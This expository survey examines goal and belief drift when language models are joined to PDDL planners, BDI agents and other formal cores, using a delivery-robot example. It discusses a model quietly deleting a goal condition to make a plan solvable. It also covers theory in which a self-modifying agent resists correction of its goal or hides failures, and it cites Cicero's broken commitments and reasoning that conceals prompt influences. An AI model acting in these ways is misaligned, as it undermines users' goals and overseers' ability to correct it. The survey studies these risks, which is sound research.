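# Goal and belief drift when language models are coupled to planners or formal agents

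## How language models and planners are joined, and what drift means

Many AI systems join a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described starting state to a described goal. People state what they want in ordinary language, which a planner cannot take as input, but a planner offers guarantees about its plans that no language model can give. The language model therefore serves as the interface, translating requests and observations into a formal language (formalization) and putting the formal results back into words (narration). The formal core is the part of the system that stores goals and beliefs in the formal language and changes them only by fixed rules. A belief here is anything the system treats as true.

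The results of each round pass through the same language model to become the input of the next, so a small mistranslation can be stored as a goal that nobody set or a fact that nobody observed. These changes are called goal drift and belief drift, respectively.

### Planners and PDDL

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked a robot with one gripper to carry a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can on a side table. The planner had the robot take the bottle to the side table, put it down, drop the can in the recycling bin, pick the bottle up again and go on to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. The language model GPT-4, planning by itself, sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, at a total cost of 31.

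A classical planning problem has five parts: the possible states of the world, the starting state, the goal states, the actions, and a transition function that gives the state each action produces. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and all the goal conditions hold after the last action. Most classical planners are sound, meaning that any plan they return is correct for the problem as written, and complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists.

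The standard notation for planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file holds the general rules: the types of object, the predicates that can be true or false of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file holds the objects, starting facts and goal of a particular case.

The example that runs through all that follows is a delivery robot in an office building. A user tells it to bring a parcel to room B and leave door A locked. Robot and parcel are both in the store room. Door A leads straight from there into room B, and a corridor leads to the same place by a longer way. The robot can unlock door A but has no means of locking it again. The problem file might read:

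```
(:objects robot1 - robot   parcel1 - parcel   door-a - door
          store corridor room-b - room)
(:init (at robot1 store) (at parcel1 store)
       (locked door-a) (joins door-a store room-b)
       (open-way store corridor) (open-way corridor room-b))
(:goal (and (at parcel1 room-b)
            (locked door-a)))
```

The domain file would contain actions for moving, picking things up, putting them down, and unlocking a door. The only effect of unlocking a door is that it is no longer locked, and no action reverses this. A planner given this goal therefore has to send the robot round by the corridor. If someone deletes `(locked door-a)` from the goal, the planner can send the robot through door A, and the plan is still valid.

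### Belief states

The problem file above treats every fact as certain, but a robot can rarely be certain of its situation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an office robot that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation given the action taken and the resulting state. The agent cannot observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states, and uses it to choose actions.

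One of their examples is a row of four cells with the goal in cell 3. The other three cells look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose it starts out equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4, so that its belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. The belief state becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450), and after a second such move (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The numbers follow from Bayes' rule:

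```
b'(s') = O(s', a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s') b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)
```

Here b is the old belief, a the action, o the observation, T the transition probability and O the observation probability. The agent can be in cell 4 after the first move only if it started there and pushed against the wall, which gives 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.3. The values for the three cells that fit the observation add up to 0.667, so the new belief for cell 4 is 0.3 / 0.667 = 0.45.

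The rule uses each observation once. Suppose the delivery robot is 90% sure that door A is locked. Its sensor reads "unlocked" for 80% of unlocked doors and 10% of locked ones. If the sensor now reads "unlocked", the robot's belief that the door is locked falls to 53%. If the same reading is counted again, perhaps because a summary of it is mistaken for a new observation, the belief falls to 12% even though there is no new evidence.

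Few language-model agents keep an explicit distribution of this kind. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), they commonly append every action and observation to a growing history, and the model infers the state from that history at each step. Ordinary PDDL also can't represent probabilities. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues had models write their assumptions directly into the PDDL problem. The models were given statistics, such as that one room is west of another 83% of the time, and treated them almost as facts.

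### Planner, formalizer, adviser

A language model can do the planning itself, writing the actions from a goal given in its prompt. The goal then exists only as text, and the beliefs exist only as the conversation history.

A formalizer writes the problem and leaves the planning to a planner. LLM+P, by Liu and colleagues, is the basic form of this design. A human expert writes the domain file once. For each new request, GPT-4 receives one worked example (a description in English and its PDDL version) and writes a problem file. A standard planner then computes the plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English. The system was tested on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, where a robot restacks blocks, it found an optimal plan for 90% of the tasks. GPT-4 planning alone found an optimal plan for 15% and a correct plan of any length for 30%. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns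 on a floor, LLM+P solved none. Most failures came from errors in the problem file, such as a missing starting fact that left the floor tiles disconnected and the problem unsolvable. Without the worked example, the system solved no tasks in any domain. In one problem file written without it, GPT-4 made up a predicate and left out the fact that a certain block was on the table.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had two open-weight models build each problem piece by piece, using commands such as one that declares a goal. A backend held the formal state and rejected malformed additions. Across 2,550 problems, 98 to 100% of the formalizations were accurate, though the requests came from templates, which is not how people write. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language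 Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of them written by people with no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 got 92 to 96% right. For half of the goals, the right answer was that the domain could not express them, but each model wrote a formal goal for between two and four of these. The same problem would arise for the delivery robot if its domain file had no predicate `locked`. The model should then report that the request does not fit, rather than write a well-formed goal that includes only the parcel.

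A language model used as an adviser has less to write, because a formal agent keeps the goal and makes the decisions while the model supplies suggestions. *Solving PDDL Planning Problems with Pretrained Large Language Models* describes an early version, in which good but imperfect model output helps a planner with its search. Bad advice can waste search time, but it does not change the goal. The related LLM-Modulo framework uses outside checkers to test what the model proposes. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for reasoning with formal arguments, a person does part of the checking. The model turns a plain-English request into a candidate formal statement, the user sees the exact formal wording, and the engine computes the consequences. A commit gate is a check that a proposed change must pass before it enters the stored goals or beliefs.

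A planner that directs language models still depends on them for facts. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues let a planner direct language-model agents that book flights and hotels. The planner decides the order of the steps but relies on agents to determine the state of the world, and the paper warns that they can get this wrong. When a booking contradicts the plan, an update agent rewrites the PDDL state before the planner tries again.

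### Once round the loop

Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, built a formalizer, PDDLego+, that goes through the whole cycle in text-based games where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. With df for the domain file, pf for the problem file and obs for the latest observation in words, each round after the first has the form

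```
(df_new, pf_new) = LLM(obs_new, df_old, pf_old)
plan             = solver(df_new, pf_new)
```

The plan runs in the game, and the game returns new text. If the solver finds no plan, its error message goes to the language model, which revises the two files. If an action in the plan fails, the game returns to its state before the plan, and the model uses the game's error message to revise the files. The success signals and error messages that a solver returns are called solver feedback.

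Here is one cycle for the delivery robot in a system of this type. The right-hand column marks each point where the language model writes something the core will rely on.

| Step | What happens | What the language model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Formalization | The user asks for the parcel in room B and door A locked | Objects, starting facts and goal |
| Solving | The planner returns a route through the corridor | Nothing; after a solver error, a repaired problem |
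| Execution | The robot sets off and stops in front of a trolley | After a failed action, a repaired problem |
| Observation | A camera image becomes a sentence about a trolley in the corridor | The sentence, if a model describes the image |
| Update | The sentence becomes a formal fact: no way through the corridor | New facts, sometimes a new sub-goal |
| Narration | The user reads that the robot is looking for another way | Nothing directly, but the user's reply depends on it |
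| Reply | The user tells the robot to go ahead | An amended goal, if the model takes the reply as a change to the request |

The user speaks twice in this cycle, while the language model can write the goal at five points: the first formalization, the two kinds of repair, the update and the reply. In PDDLego+ the facts and the current goal share one problem file, so the model can also change the goal when it corrects a fact. Some of these changes are intentional, since an agent that has not yet found what it is looking for needs a sub-goal such as reaching an unexplored room.

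The rewriting also improves results. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the language model, PDDLego+ succeeded in 86% of trials in a navigation game and 38% in a harder household game. An earlier version without repairs succeeded in 49% and 3%, and the language model planning by itself in 52% and 5%. Solver feedback is good at exposing certain mistakes, which *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as missing objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete starting facts. It does not test faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement means what the original request or observation meant, because a solver succeeds or fails on the problem as generated, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) observes.

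### What counts as drift

Goal drift is an unintended change in the goal that a system stores or pursues in practice. Belief drift is an unintended change in what a system treats as true, one that the evidence does not justify.

The clearest case is a change in the stored content. Suppose the trolley left enough room to pass. The camera sentence was accurate, but the language model wrongly translated it into a fact that the corridor was closed, so the core now holds a belief that the evidence never supported. Because door A must also stay locked, the planner reports that no plan exists. The language model then repairs the problem and removes `(locked door-a)` from the goal. Belief drift has led to goal drift, even though every file was well formed.

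Behaviour can also depart from stored content that has not changed. For example, the problem file may keep both goal conditions while the robot still unlocks door A, because the program that turns plan steps into motor commands chose a shorter route. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measure this kind of goal drift in *Technical Report*. Their language-model agents manage a simulated stock portfolio under a goal fixed in the system prompt, such as keeping emissions low, while emails and news items encourage them to seek profit. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in goal-aligned stocks falls below the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents resist such pressure well, but often drift too when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

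A model's actions can diverge from its beliefs in the same way. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had an open-weight model walk through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated its belief about the current state from its internal activations and the value it attached to each state from its choices. They then computed how much less expected value its move had than the best move under that belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. These measurements of single decisions show that a model can fail to act on a correct belief, but they provide little evidence about whether the gap widens over time.

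A change that the user or new evidence justifies is a revision, not drift, however large it is. If the user writes that the cleaners need door A open, the condition should be removed. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) makes the same distinction for a related problem, how well an agent tracks its users' changing opinions. It counts a change of opinion as revision if new evidence caused it and as drift if the model's repeated nudging did. The two look alike from outside, so measurements that ignore the cause will mix them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as any change in what a model states or does once context has built up, which includes sensible updates as well as drift.

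### Three views on where goals and beliefs belong

One view is that the formal core should control both. The language model may propose changes, but they take effect only if they meet fixed rules, and `(locked door-a)` stays in the goal until someone with the authority to remove it does so. A second view is that the language model should hold the goal, because any formal version is a partial translation. The user presumably had a reason for wanting the door locked, and a model with access to the whole conversation may respect that reason in situations the PDDL goal does not cover. A third view treats what the user says as evidence about what the user wants, so neither the sentence nor its translation is the goal. The core should hold a probability distribution over possible goals and update it with each remark, much as the agent in the corridor updates its estimate of its position.

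The disagreement depends on four questions, all at least partly testable. The first is whether planner feedback corrects the wording of a goal or changes the goal the user asked for. The more it changes the goal, the stronger the case for preventing the model from altering it. The second is whether beliefs remain supported by evidence when a language model writes them and later takes its own output as input. The third is whether storing a goal outside the model prevents drift over long runs, given that an agent can depart from a goal that remains unaltered in its prompt. The fourth is what an authoritative formal core can still guarantee, and with what drawbacks, when everything that enters or leaves it must be translated. The case for such a core depends on the answer.

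## The view that the formal core should own goals and beliefs

In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) describes the division of labour this view requires, in which generative models can suggest beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding software adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules.

The main argument for this view is that nobody can list in advance the mistakes a language model will make, whereas people can read the rules that govern a store of goals and beliefs and prove things about them. When the delivery robot's corridor seems blocked, for example, a language model bound by such rules can propose another route or report a failure, but it cannot delete `(locked door-a)`. The user learns that the robot can't deliver the parcel as requested, which is inconvenient but better than finding the door open later.

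### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, worked the idea out for planning in the LLM-Modulo framework, whose outside checkers they call critics. With the delivery robot as the example, one pass goes as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan, such as unlocking door A and carrying the parcel through.
2. A translation step, which may also use a language model, converts the plan into the format each critic needs.
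3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct. For PDDL problems this can be VAL, a standard plan validator, which would find that the door ends up unlocked. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences, and these may be language models.
4. A controller pools the criticisms into a new prompt. They can range from a bare rejection to a full list of errors or a suggested partial plan. The model then writes another candidate.
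5. Once every hard critic passes a candidate, the system accepts it.

The hard critics are sound, so any plan they accept is correct for the problem as written. The system finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a good candidate.

Inside this loop the model writes only plans, so criticism cannot lead it to change the goal, whereas an error message in PDDLego+ can. But the model has more influence before the loop starts. Kambhampati and colleagues also want it to help users fill in the details of vague requests and help experts write the domain model that the critics rely on. If a user overlooks a missing door condition at that stage, VAL will pass every plan that goes through door A.

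In the experiments behind the framework, an average of about 12% of the plans that GPT-4 wrote by itself ran without errors and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of criticism from VAL, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. But in a graph-colouring test, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave only its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

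### The case after models learned to plan

LLM-Modulo started from the premise that language models cannot plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argued that these models retrieve approximate answers from memory instead of reasoning. The main evidence was that GPT-4's performance collapsed when researchers gave actions and objects unfamiliar names, a change that makes no difference to an ordinary planner.

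That premise no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including some Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks. The language models worked without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. The updated results include Google's 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

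| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead was uneven. It solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 in another where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Its reasoning also showed that it recognised four of the domains by their structure even with random names, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names.

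The case for a formal core therefore now rests on guarantees and inspection. A sound planner's plans do not need outside validation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a validator had to establish which of its plans were valid. *LeanPlan* (2026) likewise notes that plans from frontier models still need outside validation.

A complete planner can also establish that no plan exists, given enough time and memory. This matters for drift because a system should not weaken a goal merely because it has failed to find a plan. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models judged single actions better as they grew larger and reasoned for longer, but hardly improved at judging whether a state was reachable at all. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to frontier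 models.

Better models can also help produce the guarantees. In *LeanPlan*, language-model agents write heuristics, which guide a planner's search by estimating the remaining cost, and proofs that these estimates are never too high. This property lets the planner guarantee a lowest-cost plan. A proof checker then accepts or rejects the proofs. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) goes further and aims for proofs that a program written by a model solves every problem in a domain. In both, a model writes the material to be checked but doesn't decide whether it is accepted, so the argument for a fixed check no longer depends on the model being a poor planner.

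The same approach works for agents that use software tools. Before anything runs, *Soteria* (2026) checks that each tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every possible execution complies with a set of policies. If the rule about door A were one of these policies, the system would reject a plan to unlock the door even after the condition had disappeared from the goal. This works only if the language model cannot edit the policies too.

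A second language model is a weaker substitute. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language-model critic that, at its best, caught 90% of faults and raised no false alarms. But the survey warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can justify that plan when asked to criticise it.

None of these checks tests whether the stored goal matches what the user meant. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that a proof checker can verify a proof of a statement that a language model wrote, but the statement itself is still the model's. The case for keeping goals in the formal core therefore has to rely on inspection of the stored goal. A two-line goal is much easier to audit than one spread over a long conversation, because it is easy to read and a program can detect when a line disappears. Inspection still requires someone who can read the formal language and knows what the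 user meant.

Performance is a poor reason for adding a separate planning stage. In robot tests with recent GPT models, *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that an extra model call to split the task into subtasks took more time without improving performance. That setup had no formal planner, so it offered no formal guarantee either.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

An agent that works for hours or days also needs rules for when to give up a goal. Researchers began studying this question in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents long before language models. Their work draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out.

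*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the three stores. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has adopted to pursue, and these must be consistent with one another. The delivery robot might desire both to deliver the parcel now and to recharge now, but it can adopt only one as an intention.

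In each cycle, a belief revision function compares new observations with existing beliefs and resolves contradictions. Another function generates possible desires from the updated beliefs and current intentions. A filter then selects the achievable ones, and the agent acts on plans for them.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, set out explicit conditions for dropping a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it, so a robot delivering a parcel keeps trying even if the corridor is blocked. A single-minded agent also drops an intention that it no longer believes it can achieve, so the robot stops when its beliefs rule out every permitted route. An open-minded agent also drops an intention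 that it no longer desires, so the robot also stops if the user cancels the request.

None of these rules allows the agent to swap a goal for an easier one. A single-minded robot may give up the delivery, but that does not permit it to unlock door A. No commitment rule therefore allows a language model to repair an unsolvable problem by deleting a condition.

The rules depend on the belief store. If a language model wrongly records that the corridor is closed, a single-minded agent will abandon an achievable delivery while following its rule exactly. On this view, the formal core therefore has to own beliefs as well as goals, because if only the goals are protected, a false belief can still make the agent drop one.

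Nowaczyk applies the BDI scheme to current systems. An adoption filter decides when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example after a person approves it. Monitors check whether circumstances still support the intention, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent may replan. Each memory entry records its source. Agiollo and Omicini object to the trend of building agents without explicit stores of goals and beliefs, because they think it undermines sound software engineering. These are arguments about good design, not experimental evidence that agents with explicit stores drift less.

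*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a BDI agent built on a language model. The model extracts beliefs and a goal from a question and writes a condition for success, typically that a belief called `final_answer` is known. Ordinary code then checks the condition. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 9.4% of 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 13.2% when it had several rounds with feedback on wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web search and poor use of tools, so the scores are weak evidence about the BDI design. A more basic limitation is that the success condition can confirm that the agent has stored an answer but not that the answer is right, so checking it with fixed code adds little if the same model writes everything the code examines.

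### When an agent would change its own goal

So far the protection has come from rules imposed on the agent. In a separate line of theory, Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent would keep its goal even if it were free to change it, since the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this claim. A utility function u gives a number to each history of actions and observations, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later steps less weight. A policy π is a rule for choosing what to do. In Hibbard's model, the policy picks both the next action a' and the policy π' that the agent will use afterwards:

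```
v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π', h a')     where (a', π') = π(h)
```

Here h is the history so far. Hibbard shows that an agent that maximises this value never replaces its policy. If switching were strictly better, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. The utility of that history is the same either way, so the advantage would have to come from what the new policy chooses next. But the current policy already makes the best choice at that point, which is a contradiction.

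The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, do without the last assumption. They show that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Each action in their model has a part that affects the world and a part that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. They define three agents:

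```
hedonistic:  Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h') + γ V(h', π) ]
ignorant:    Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ V(h', π) ]
realistic:   Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h')  + γ V(h', π_next) ]
```

Q is the value of taking action a after history h, E is the expected value over possible observations, and h' is the history one step later. V is the value of everything after that, calculated in the same way. The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy whatever it modifies. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its future behaviour from the policy it will have after the modification.

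Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug allows it to submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing properly. If it submitted the command, it would have no reason to play well and, from the next step on, would earn 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

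| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects to be fully satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present step and 0.9 × 1 for the poor play that follows, so it refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function.

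This makes the realistic agent safe only in that it keeps its original goal. If the designers got that goal wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A delivery robot of this kind whose goal lost the door condition in translation would have a reason to prevent the user from restoring it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

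### Goals rewritten from outside

These theorems cover changes that the agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude changes made by someone else, and Hibbard assumes that the environment has no write access to the agent's program. A language model that can edit the problem file breaks that assumption. When it deletes `(locked door-a)`, the core receives a different problem and cannot compare the new goal with the old one, so even a realistic agent would have no defence.

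An ordinary PDDL planner does not need the theorems while it is planning, because none of its actions can alter its goal. The risk arises between planning runs and depends on who can write to the file.

The theory does offer a useful test for proposed changes, which is whether they serve the current goal. A system that accepts a repaired problem because the planner can now solve it is measuring success by the new goal, just as the hedonistic agent does. A plan that leaves door A unlocked would still fail by the old goal.

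If the core also had a realistic model of the interface, it would predict that reporting "no plan exists" may lead the language model to weaken the goal. That would give it a reason to hide failures and to block corrections from the user, which arrive through the same interface. In practice it is safer to restrict write access with a commit gate and to let an authorised person overrule the stored goal.

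### Cicero

Cicero, which Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta presented in 2022, is an early example of a planner controlling a language model. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero used the conversations to help predict what the other players would do, and its planner used those predictions to choose moves. The language model then wrote messages based on the planned moves. Dialogue could therefore change Cicero's predictions and moves, but not its goal of winning territory.

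*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. Its strength seems to have come mostly from planning. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), while the best form of communication added only 0.2 compared with sending random messages, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

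People persuaded Cicero to change its moves in 8.6% of their attempts, compared with 21.1% when they tried to persuade other people. Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts. The 8.6% figure is encouraging for the view that the formal core should own goals and beliefs, since outside language rarely redirected the planner. But it could equally mean that Cicero ignored useful offers, and the study did not measure how often following a suggestion would have been wise.

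Its messages did not always match its actions. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of the messages people sent to each other. However, only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real. A player can also break a commitment without intending to deceive, by changing plans after sending a message and not telling the recipient. A delivery robot can likewise tell its user it will take the corridor and then replan, so controlling what the language model says at one moment does not keep its earlier statements true.

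Cicero's task was also easier than that of most systems that join a language model to a planner. The rules of Diplomacy fix the goal and the board shows the exact position of every piece, so no language model had to translate a user's request into a goal or a camera image into facts.

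## The view that the language model should hold the goal

Unlike the rules of Diplomacy, which define winning completely, a request to a delivery robot leaves much unsaid, because people omit whatever they expect the listener to know. The formal goal of having the parcel in room B and door A locked describes only the final state. If the robot were able to lock doors, a planner could send it through door A and have it lock the door afterwards. This plan meets the goal but fails a user who wanted the door kept shut because opening it sets off an alarm. PDDL can also require a door to stay locked throughout, but somebody has to think of adding that requirement. If a fire started and door A was the only way out, hardly any user would want it locked, but the formal goal makes no exception for fires.

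On the second view, the user's sentence remains the goal, and the language model interprets it as circumstances change, using the planner only as a tool. The model writes a PDDL problem for the task at hand, compares the resulting plan with the sentence and discards the problem. If it leaves out `(locked door-a)` once, it can still include the condition next time, because it starts again from the original request. However, it can also make a new mistake each time it translates the sentence.

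The model cannot hold a goal in quite the way a database holds a fact. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) explains that older knowledge-based systems had a "tell" operation that added a statement to a permanent store, and that language models have no equivalent. If a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive, it can use that fact for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old answer. A goal given in conversation also lasts only as long as its text stays in the prompt. This view therefore still needs a store of text outside the model, but it gives the model the authority to decide what the text means.

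### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, defend goals in ordinary language on grounds of safety. Their argument has five steps:

1. A language agent stores its goals, beliefs, plans and observations as sentences that people can read.
2. The surrounding program passes these sentences to a language model, which plans from them. The sentences therefore play the part that desires and beliefs play in a person.
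3. The model has enough common sense to understand a goal as its author meant it.
4. The agent therefore behaves as folk psychology predicts. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they want and believe.
5. People can therefore predict the agent's behaviour by reading its files, add limits such as "do not harm humans", and stop it if its plans look dangerous.

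Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals, and records what it observes as sentences. A language model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One resident, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes, as anyone who had read his goal would have expected.

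To support the claim about common sense, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare language agents with agents trained on numerical rewards. One agent was supposed to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to turn the red brick over. Another, trained to open chests where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use. A language model can read the instruction "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and understand that keys are useful only for opening chests.

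These examples are weaker evidence against planners than against reward functions. A PDDL goal that the red brick be on the blue one already rules out turning it over, and collecting spare keys does not help a planner reach its goal. A PDDL goal's weakness is that it leaves conditions out, as with the alarm on door A. Common sense also has limits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent that discovers an intelligent form of life while mining the seabed, out of contact with people. They accept that it might well keep mining, though they think a human might too.

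They conclude that language agents greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI. They lower an initial estimate of about 10% to 1.9% on modest assumptions and 0.05% on stronger ones. The reliability of these figures depends on the five steps and on how far they chose to lower each probability.

### Whether the text drives behaviour

Anyone can open the file and confirm that an agent's goals are written in readable text, but a model might understand a goal perfectly without pursuing it. The claims about control, prediction and oversight also require that the text drives what the agent does. If it doesn't, reading the files gives people false confidence.

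There is good evidence that text strongly influences a model's choices. The grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the model's reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and only 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made from that prompt. A second test added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if its probability for its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if it was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

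However, the same study gives reasons to doubt that people can follow a decision by reading the model's reasoning as it is written. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. When the model stated a choice in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). Its stated beliefs also explained little about why its preference changed. Of the 682 changes in preferred move, only 14 coincided with any of its answers about the current state becoming right or wrong. The study tested one fairly small model, so stronger models may behave differently.

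In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the folk-psychology claim on a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

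For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power above chance. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often chose differently when the same decision was presented as a bet. This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on beliefs, and suggests that their argument has become stronger as models have improved. But each test was a one-off decision about a yes-or-no question, so the results don't show whether an agent keeps acting on a stored goal through a long task.

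Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether the underlying model might secretly pursue goals of its own. They reply that nobody tells the model its answers are driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. That reply is less convincing now that developers train models specifically to act as agents. Their stronger reply is that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while the agent runs, so any long-term scheme would have to be written in the agent's memory, where people could find it. However, people would find it only if they looked and the text expressed the scheme clearly.

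A related worry is that a model's written reasoning may not mention what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would argue for an answer hinted at in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4, and they add that nobody would give an agent biased prompts. But a planner's output can bias the prompt without anyone intending it. For example, a message that no plan exists while door A stays locked is a strong hint to drop the requirement that it stay locked.

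### Inner Monologue

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes an early robot system that kept the goal and feedback in the same text. A language model chose the robot's next action from a list of skills the robot had already learned. The prompt began with the user's instruction, and after each action the system added a line of text, such as a note that the action had failed, a list of visible objects or a remark from a person. The model then chose the next action based on the whole prompt.

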